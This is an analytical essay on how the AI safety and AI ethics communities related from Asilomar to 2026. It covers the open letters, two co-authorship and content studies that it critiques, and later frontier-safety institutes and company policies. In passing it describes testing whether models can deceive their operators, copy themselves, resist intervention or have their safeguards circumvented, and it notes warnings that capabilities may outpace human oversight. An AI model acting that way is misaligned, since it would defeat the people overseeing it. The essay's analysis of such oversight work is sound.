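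Later critics were harsher. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender objected to journalists who described AI ethics and AI safety as two sides of a "schism". She called this description ahistorical and called fears of rogue AI "fantasies". Someone who thinks this will probably have less respect for a document that gives those fears their own heading. But she was writing about the public debate of 2023, so her post is weak evidence of how people reacted to the IEEE or the Partnership several years earlier.

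Hagendorff overlooked the existential risks in the Asilomar principles altogether, so any objections he had to the principles weren't about their attention to extinction. His oversight suggests that some readers barely noticed that the principles combined catastrophic and everyday harms.

People worried about advanced AI had the opposite complaint, that a broad agreement had too little substance. Alexander called most of the draft Asilomar principles "generic platitudes", such as the idea that AI's benefits should go to everybody. When attendees debated the principles over lunch, he had a good discussion at his own table, but he heard that some people elsewhere rolled their eyes at the project and that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Metzinger wrote in the opinion article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the Commission's guidelines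 "ignore long-term risks", which is slightly unfair because the text still mentions them. He objected that the subject had nearly vanished from the document, not that it shared space with privacy.

This kind of vagueness is a drawback of combining catastrophic and everyday harms, because people who disagree about superintelligence can more easily agree on a platitude. Losing members or public trust would be more serious, but the only evidence of either is the unconfirmed threat in Brussels.

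### What people gained from being in one room

Defenders of mixed groups thought the meetings were valuable in themselves. In Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, Lin told the Future of Life Institute that the highlights of Asilomar were "about the people". In Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, he says the principles were hard to write because the field had "no cohesive identity". Alexander shared a car from the airport with two computer scientists, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a UN chemical weapons inspector. In Finlay (2021), *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, the acting director likewise defended the Partnership as a community that crosses sectors, disciplines and borders. Even Access Now wrote that it had learned from its peers in the Partnership.

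Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups can share a conference while holding parallel sessions, or divide the work so neatly that nobody studies how fairness and alignment affect each other. Problems that concern both fields may then go unnoticed, and researchers in one may reinvent ideas from the other. The Partnership's report on risk scores is a better defence of mixed groups than the fact that their members met, because its members debated and agreed on ten requirements. But that agreement concerned an everyday harm, and the members who disagreed were not divided over superintelligence.

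Respectability was a clearer gain. Alexander described the conference as partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One speaker told of a young researcher who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest too. Alexander joked that sessions on weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs gave cautious scientists a reason to attend, and that they could say they had heard about superintelligence only because they happened to be nearby. Prominent researchers, including public sceptics, came and heard respected colleagues applaud AI safety research. Alexander thought this led people to believe that everyone considered the work valuable, whether or not everyone did.

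He was one sympathetic guest, and any of three other developments could have made the subject more respectable without a session on unemployment. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, thousands of people had signed the 2015 open letter, and attendees were talking about the large grants they had won. A similar effect on officials is harder to find. Two years after Asilomar, the Commission's experts moved AGI to a footnote. The Future of Life Institute could still cite the principles, and its 2023 letter calling for a pause described them as "widely-endorsed".

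Alexander and his opponents largely agree about how this worked. He thought familiar topics had made superintelligence easier to discuss and called the effort "wildly successful", while Blue and Hogan think the institute borrowed legitimacy it should not have had. They disagree mostly about whether the risk deserves the attention. The organisers told Alexander in his invitation that the risks under discussion ranged from unemployment to drones to superintelligence, which counts against the more serious charge that they lured people to Asilomar under false pretences.

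## Did the two research communities come together or drift apart?

In March 2023 prominent AI ethics researchers attacked the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), even though it covered both kinds of harm and cited their work. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later another nonprofit warned only of extinction, leaving out everyday harms. Two teams have since tried to measure the distance between the communities by analysing thousands of research papers. They found that the communities are separate but seem more indifferent to each other than hostile.

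### A letter with both kinds of harm

In one paragraph of the letter, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. The Asilomar principles had separated such harms under headings, but the letter listed them together. The letter, which more than 31,000 people signed, made equally mixed demands, including watermarks to identify machine-made content, audits, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

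The first footnote lists works on AI's risks in alphabetical order, so Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes second, after "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper compares language models to parrots because the models produce plausible text without understanding it.

The four replied within days. They agreed with several of the recommendations and had proposed some themselves, including watermarking, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization", but were dismayed by the number of computing professionals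 involved. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) took their side and called for binding rules to protect people now.

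Mitchell's criticism is partly fair. The letter raises propaganda and jobs as choices about the future, and it doesn't mention discrimination or privacy. But the two sides were closer on policy than their language suggests, since both wanted watermarks and more accountability for companies.

Unlike Access Now when it left the Partnership on AI, these four researchers objected to combining catastrophic and everyday harms, because they thought the discussion of digital minds was drawing attention away from proposals they supported. They would probably have disliked a letter about superintelligence alone even more. So adding everyday harms probably didn't cause their hostility, but it didn't win them over either.

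### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, took the opposite approach by publishing a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

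The Center deliberately left everyday harms out of its statement. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it acknowledged a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks but said people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones. The short statement was meant to make that easier. At Asilomar in 2017, by contrast, sessions on weapons and lost jobs had given cautious scientists a respectable reason to attend. By 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories were willing to sign a warning about extinction alone.

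The Center did not dismiss present harms. Its newsletter the following week, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, also listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weapons, and the Center for AI Safety wrote there that it hoped to build a broad coalition. It had just endorsed three existing proposals in the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, with reasons that would appeal to each community:

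- Legal liability: AI Now had argued that developers should not escape responsibility through a standard disclaimer. The Center thought liability would help people harmed by bias or misinformation, and would give companies a reason to put safety first.
- Scrutiny during development: AI Now wanted companies to answer for their data and design choices as well as their finished products. The Center thought this could reduce bias and also help to stop systems from learning the wrong goals.
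- Human oversight: the European Union's proposed AI Act would let a person override a harmful decision. The Center thought such a person could catch a biased result or shut down a hazardous system.

This closely resembles the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended. The Center was open about wanting to slow research on AI capabilities, a motive that others might not share. But it could endorse AI Now's ideas without AI Now's cooperation, so the document is better evidence of goodwill on one side than of an alliance.

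The AI ethics community's main academic conference, on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), published its own statement in June. Its executive committee wrote that the field had long anticipated harms from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", and urged policymakers to use the tools researchers had already developed. The statement does not mention extinction. More than 250 members of the community signed, including Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, and Sarah Myers West of AI Now. Roman Yampolskiy, who had helped write the IEEE's chapter on superintelligence, also signed, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield, who had both worked on existential risk at Cambridge. The broad wording, like that of the 2015 open letter, made it easy for people with different fears to sign.

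Another signer, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson, cited a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper that warns of extinction, similarly says that dealing with present and future harms is "not a question of either/or". Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold of the think tank CSET gave a more tactical reason for the two camps to make peace. In an article summarised in CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside*, they warned that while "doomers" and "ethicists" attacked each other, technology companies and investors were preparing to oppose any practical controls.

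The Future of Life Institute has since alternated between wider and narrower sets of concerns. In October 2023 it joined the campaign group Encode Justice in calling for policies on both present harms and emerging threats. In September 2025 it published a statement, now signed by more than 134,000 people, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus on its safety. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 returned to a wider range of concerns, including human dignity, concentrated power, and machines taking over people's roles.

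None of this shows that the communities were drifting apart. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that the tensions were already several years old and that open letters, press coverage and social media had made them more noticeable. A few famous people can also quarrel while hundreds of others work together quietly or never think about each other.

### Who writes papers with whom?

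Checking who works together is one way to look past the famous names. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one field and "mixed" if they came from both, then labelled each author the same way from all of that person's papers.

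| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

For their main result, Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join people from the same field, was 83.1 percent. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who both work exclusively on safety or both work exclusively on ethics.

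That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the last row of their table, where 51 percent of the same authors are mixed. Their other figures help explain the discrepancy: 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stay within their own field. If there are 100 links between the two fields, these rates imply about 277 links within safety (277 out of 377 is 73.5 percent) and 214 within ethics (214 out of 314 is 68.2 percent). In total, 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, stay within a field. The numbers match, but only because this calculation has two groups and no third for mixed authors.

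Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left the mixed authors out or sorted them into the two fields. Under their own definitions, leaving them out would make homophily 100 percent. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them mixed, so no two pure authors from different fields could be linked. Most likely, they assigned each mixed author to the field that person leaned towards. If so, the 83.1 percent means that people who lean towards one field mostly write with others who lean the same way. This is still a sign of separation, since two groups of equal size would have about 50 percent if people chose co-authors at random, but it is a much weaker finding than one about people who work in only one field.

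The method also pushes both numbers up. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both their labels, so two people who wrote only two papers, both together, will always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels and by rearranging the links at random, but neither test removes this similarity. The 51 percent may be too high as well, because the safety keywords include general words such as "testing" and "explainability". Someone who studies biased hiring software could be counted as a mixed author just for mentioning that she tested it.

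Roytburg and Miller's second headline result is that about 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They found the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people. The top 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 5 percent were still on 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, not from a small group specifically linking the two fields.

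They also call the connections fragile because the chains through the top 1 percent disappeared when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1 percent is only about 46 people, and the same thing happened with shuffled labels.

A less prominent result gives a better idea of the distance between the two fields, which are distinct but still connected. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with the 21.5 percent they would expect by chance. The figure was 23.6 percent for two safety researchers and only 15.0 percent for two ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to connect with safety researchers than with each other.

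### Which papers discuss the other field?

Co-authorship shows who works together, but not what they think of the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied this by looking at what the papers say. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and other authors. They then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, which gives four categories:

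| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The total is 3,536, because they could not get the full text of 19 papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether researchers refused. A paper on making image recognition more reliable gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions AI ethics, even if its subject gave the researchers no reason to. Most papers on heart disease don't discuss cancer either, and that isn't evidence that cardiologists are hostile to oncologists. The 95.4 percent is therefore a good measure of how specialised the papers are but a poor one of hostility or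 neglect.

The instructions to the model also exclude much of the overlap that Amodei and colleagues hoped for in 2016. A paper that combines a fairness measure with a technique for making systems more robust does not count as integrating the fields unless it treats fairness and robustness as concerns of the two fields and connects them. Work that is useful to both communities can therefore still count as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out research labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into the study of safety and is a natural place to look for links between the two communities.

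The smaller categories are less certain than the large one. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, including 100 that the model had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, but by then they were no longer independent judges. If 2 percent of the papers the model called disengaged were misclassified, the other three categories would gain about 67 papers and grow by two-fifths, though the disengaged share would still be more than 93 percent.

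Only 32 papers, less than 1 percent of the total, were confrontational, so the public quarrel of 2023 was not typical of what researchers write in their papers. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent). Some argued, for instance, that fears about losing control depend on AI having abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to try to connect the two fields (2.14 percent against 1.19 percent). About 40 percent of safety papers mentioned the other field, compared with 25 percent of ethics papers, though most of the mentions were superficial.

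Even the papers that dealt seriously with both fields seldom rejected a concern outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to record the positions that the 163 papers outside the disengaged category took on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 positions, 71 percent were endorsements, 26 percent were qualified, and only 1.4 percent disputed the risk or remedy. The researchers did not check these results against an independent judgment, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but endorsements far outnumbered disputes.

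When the two fields ignore each other, a team working on one problem can make another worse without noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both private and robust is harder than doing either alone. They recommend that the two fields study conflicts between safeguards together and ask who is harmed by them.

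Using a generous count, Roytburg and Miller found that about half of the people with at least two papers have touched on both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a strict one and found that fewer than 4 percent of papers seriously combine the two. Both findings can be true if many researchers move between the fields without writing about how the fields are related.

### Were they ever closer?

Neither Roytburg and Miller's study nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's can show whether the two communities drifted apart or came together after 2016–2020, because neither gives a separate measure of how close they were in those years. The papers Roytburg and Miller studied start in 2020, when the period of shared principles and mixed committees was ending, and their measures of separation combine all the years up to 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample includes ethics papers from as early as 2018, when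 both conferences began, but their counts for the four categories also combine all the years.

The only trend over time comes from a side analysis by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who used software to compare the language of titles and abstracts by year of publication. The two fields' papers were becoming more similar, and safety papers in particular were moving closer to the average ethics paper. This may mean safety researchers have taken up more of the ethics community's subjects, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may simply be making academic prose more uniform. Both fields also study language models now, so they would share more vocabulary even if their priorities had not changed.

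It is even harder to say whether bundling made a difference. The people who wrote joint principles or sat on mixed boards were a tiny fraction of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data, many of whom may never have read the Asilomar principles. Both fields also gained new subjects, funders and recruits as language models improved, which could have changed who worked together far more than any committee did. A better test would measure how researchers' co-authors and citations changed after they joined mixed groups such as the Partnership on AI, and compare those changes with the changes for similar researchers who did not join.

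## What did later frontier-safety institutions keep and drop?

From 2023 on, governments and companies tested the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, for dangerous abilities, often before release. The groups of the 2010s had only recommended such testing. A frontier-safety institution is a body that tests or limits these models because of severe risks, or a company policy with the same purpose. The British government set up the first state body of this kind in November 2023 to study both catastrophic and everyday harms. In February 2025, a different British government removed bias from the harms it was to study.

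### Britain's institute before and after February 2025

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers set four priorities for testing models:

- Dual-use capabilities: could a model help someone carry out cyberattacks, make biological or chemical weapons, or run a large disinformation campaign?
- Societal impacts: does it produce biased output, invade privacy, manipulate people, weaken trust in institutions or add to systemic discrimination?
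- System safety and security: can determined people get round its safeguards or steal it?
- Loss of control: can it deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene?

The institute's list is about as broad as the Asilomar principles, but the institute also had staff and a budget. It was not a regulator, and it would not declare any system safe or have any authority over releases.

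The UK AI Safety Institute's work on everyday harms went beyond a mention in a policy paper. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave software that checks training data for bias as its example of a technical tool. By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive neuroscientist, to direct its research on societal impacts.

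On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department wrote in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle said in it that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

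The government narrowed the institute's remit and described this as a clarification. The words "centre on" make the statement defensible, because bias had only been part of one of the four priorities. But anyone who had read the founding paper would have expected the institute to test for bias, and now it would not.

Kyle still had the institute work on some everyday harms, though. He added a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on problems that were already hurting people, such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also kept loss of control, warning MPs that risks might come "from the models themselves". He removed the harms that arise when a respectable organisation uses AI in an ordinary way. A new COMPAS would fall outside the renamed institute's focus, because its maker, Northpointe, was not a criminal or a hostile state, and the software was not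 out of control.

Some of the research on society continued. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute still featured its study of how chatbots persuade people, which had appeared in *Science*. The founding list included persuasion both as a tool for malicious people and as a harm to society, so it remained a research topic after the change that removed bias.

By the end of 2026, loss of control had moved to the top of the British agenda. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of a letter from the institute aloud to a parliamentary committee. Byrne (2026) transcribed these passages in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute told Burnham that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that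 there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four international guardrails proposed by Burnham. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good. None of the four mentions discrimination or privacy. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

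### An American centre with three names

The US government set up an AI Safety Institute soon after Britain did, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In its 2024 strategy, NIST listed the lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI among the problems it had to solve.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI, act as industry's main contact in government, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick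 left out bias, privacy and jobs and, unlike Kyle, loss of control. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed.

The centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its name now includes superintelligence, which the European Commission's experts had put in a footnote in 2019. Officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It continued to work with outside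 partners. In October, Scale AI released a benchmark of models' risks in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the centre, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

President Trump chose a narrower trigger still in an executive order of 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

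1. Officials develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model passes the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order cannot be used to create a licence. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would not be covered. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

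### What makes a company hold back a model

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By then, four of the five companies that launched the Partnership on AI in 2016 belonged to the Forum. Unlike the Partnership, the Forum admits only companies that build frontier models. It has concentrated on dangers to public safety and national security, especially biological, chemical and cyber threats. At the launch, the founders praised the Partnership and said they would look for ways to work with it, rather than presenting the Forum as its replacement.

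The companies' own policies are narrower and more exact. They use "if-then" commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The main triggers in its 2024 version were substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model gave significant help with such weapons.

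OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the list to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It would now track a risk only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

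A biased hiring program would fail that test even at a very large scale. If it wrongly rejected 100,000 people and each lost $10,000 in wages, the total of $1 billion would be less than a hundredth of the loss OpenAI counts as severe, and a court could in principle order compensation. The companies test new models for bias and often publish the results, but under these policies no bias score would hold back a release.

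The companies made different choices about which harms to cover. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Both firms were looking at similar models, so the difference probably came from how they judged the risk and what each was willing to commit to.

### Two lists in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers more everyday harms than any of these policies. It bans social scoring, for example, and classifies AI used to hire workers, judge credit or estimate someone's risk of reoffending as "high-risk". Makers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. The Act's rules on frontier models are in a separate chapter and apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A systemic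 risk is one that stems from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

That definition leaves plenty of room for discrimination. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, has less. Under its safety chapter, published in July 2025, companies must always assess four risks:

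- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large numbers of people.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company makes the first judgment about whether one exists. The experts writing the code put large-scale discrimination on the main list in the first draft, in November 2024. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, and civil society groups objected.

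This is a milder change than Kyle's. Someone in Europe rejected by a biased hiring tool can still rely on the rest of the Act, and a regulator for high-risk uses can act even if the company that made the underlying model hasn't declared a systemic risk. The gap is in harms that come from the model itself and spread through thousands of products, each too minor to count as high-risk.

The Act also addresses two issues that the Commission's expert group argued over in 2019. The first was the four red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed. The Act partly covers three of them by banning social scoring, restricting live facial recognition by police in public places, and requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It doesn't cover the fourth, autonomous weapons, because it excludes military systems. The second issue was self-improving AI, which the group had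 reduced to a footnote. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and loss of control is now one of the four risks that everyone who follows the code must consider.

### Reports, summits and associations with longer lists

Bodies that write reports or convene meetings, rather than test models, have found it easier to keep both kinds of harm in scope. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and also called for work on fairness, bias and privacy. They asked for a scientific report, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it and placed the secretariat in its new institute.

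The first full International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control along with bias, privacy, jobs, copyright and the environment. Bengio and his colleagues limited the second, in February 2026, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept jobs as a topic and added a section on threats to human autonomy, but dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second report still combines catastrophic and everyday harms, but is closer in scope to the narrower bodies than the first was.

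The summits moved in the opposite direction, broadening their agenda beyond severe risks. After Bletchley's "AI Safety Summit" came one in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frontier-safety policies. The French government called its meeting in February 2025 the "AI Action Summit" and centred its closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. A year later, "safe and trusted AI" was only one of seven themes at India's "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Severe risks stayed on the programme alongside farming, education and access to computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris meeting a missed opportunity because of this broader focus. But access to computing power matters greatly to countries that have little of it, so a host who wanted most of the world to attend had good reason to set a broad agenda.

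The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is named for both the safety and ethics communities. Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2015 research agenda, leads it, and it held its first conference in Paris just before the 2025 summit. It brings researchers together but has no power over models. It comes closest to what Baum had in mind in 2018, a professional group for anyone who thinks AI should benefit society.

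The Future of Life Institute, which limited its 2018 grants to AGI, has taken up everyday harms again. Its 2025 statement concerned superintelligence alone, but its AI Safety Index grades the leading companies separately on current harms and existential safety. In 2026 the institute also ran a campaign on AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The complaint about companions concerns attachment and manipulation, a different sort of everyday harm from those Crawford wrote about in 2016, and one that could affect anyone with a phone, whatever their race or income.

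The table shows which harms each text names as subjects for testing, regulation or review. "No" means that the harm is not a named subject, even if the text mentions it in passing.

| Body or text | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control | Discrimination | Privacy | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute at its founding, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK institute after renaming, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Excluded | No | No |
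| US centre (CAISI), 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US executive order, 2026 | Cyberattacks only | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Yes | Partly (self-improvement) | No | No | No |
| EU code, risks always assessed, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act as a whole, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hiring and management |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
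| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The AI principles of the 2010s routinely covered discrimination, but of the 2025 and 2026 texts discussed here, only the first International AI Safety Report mentions it.

### People and ideas that carried over

Several people were involved in both the earlier groups and the later ones. Paul Christiano, a member of the IEEE's committee on AGI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later co-founded Anthropic. Anca Dragan, who had signed the Asilomar principles, and Allan Dafoe, who had written Oxford's governance agenda, announced Google DeepMind's framework with Helen King in 2024. Bengio had been one of the researchers behind the Montréal Declaration.

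In Britain, Jade Leung helped run Dafoe's governance group in Oxford before she joined the government. She "played a leading role in establishing" the AI Security Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and was its chief technology officer until September 2026. The Oxford group, now independent, is still associated with the institute.

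These careers are documented, but they are limited evidence, because in 2023 anyone who wanted to test models for dangerous abilities had to hire from a small pool, and most people in it had passed through the same few places. The continuity is also lopsided, since nearly everyone on this list came from the AI safety community. The British institute's founding paper promised to build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, but only as a source of outside expertise.

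The closest match in ideas is between the companies' if-then policies and the special reviews, with triggers fixed in advance, that the IEEE's committee on AGI recommended in 2016. Anthropic's 2023 policy took much the same approach, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lists self-improvement, the committee's own example, as a trigger. There is also a personal connection, since Christiano later founded the research group whose evaluation team advised Anthropic on its policy. The companies could plausibly have drawn on the committee's chapter, but none is known to have credited it, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power had long used similar thresholds.

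The policies are also more specific than Asilomar's principle 21, since OpenAI's framework uses numbers to define severe harm. Stix and Maas had wanted agreements that specified safety tests, and the companies reached them once they stopped trying to include everyone's concerns.

Michelle Donelan, the minister who introduced the British institute, explicitly acknowledged the older debate by quoting I. J. Good, who had warned of self-improving machines in 1965: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." She then promised to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" to the "scientific and empirical". The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites the 2019 ethics guidelines. The Act drew on their principles about privacy and fairness, but its material on self-improving models had to come from elsewhere.

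### Why did the lists get shorter?

Bias is a useful test of the possible reasons, because a government removed it by name.

There is little evidence that founders chose narrow remits because they had learned from the 2010s that mixing the two kinds of harm leads to vague documents. The British began with one of the broadest remits in the table and narrowed it later, and neither Kyle nor Lutnick mentioned Asilomar, the Partnership on AI or any other earlier group. Donelan's remark about speculation was a reaction to the old debate, but she made it while introducing a paper that covered bias. The explanation fits the companies somewhat better, because their policies were narrow from the start and some of the people behind them had seen the earlier efforts firsthand, but nobody involved is known to have given it as a reason.

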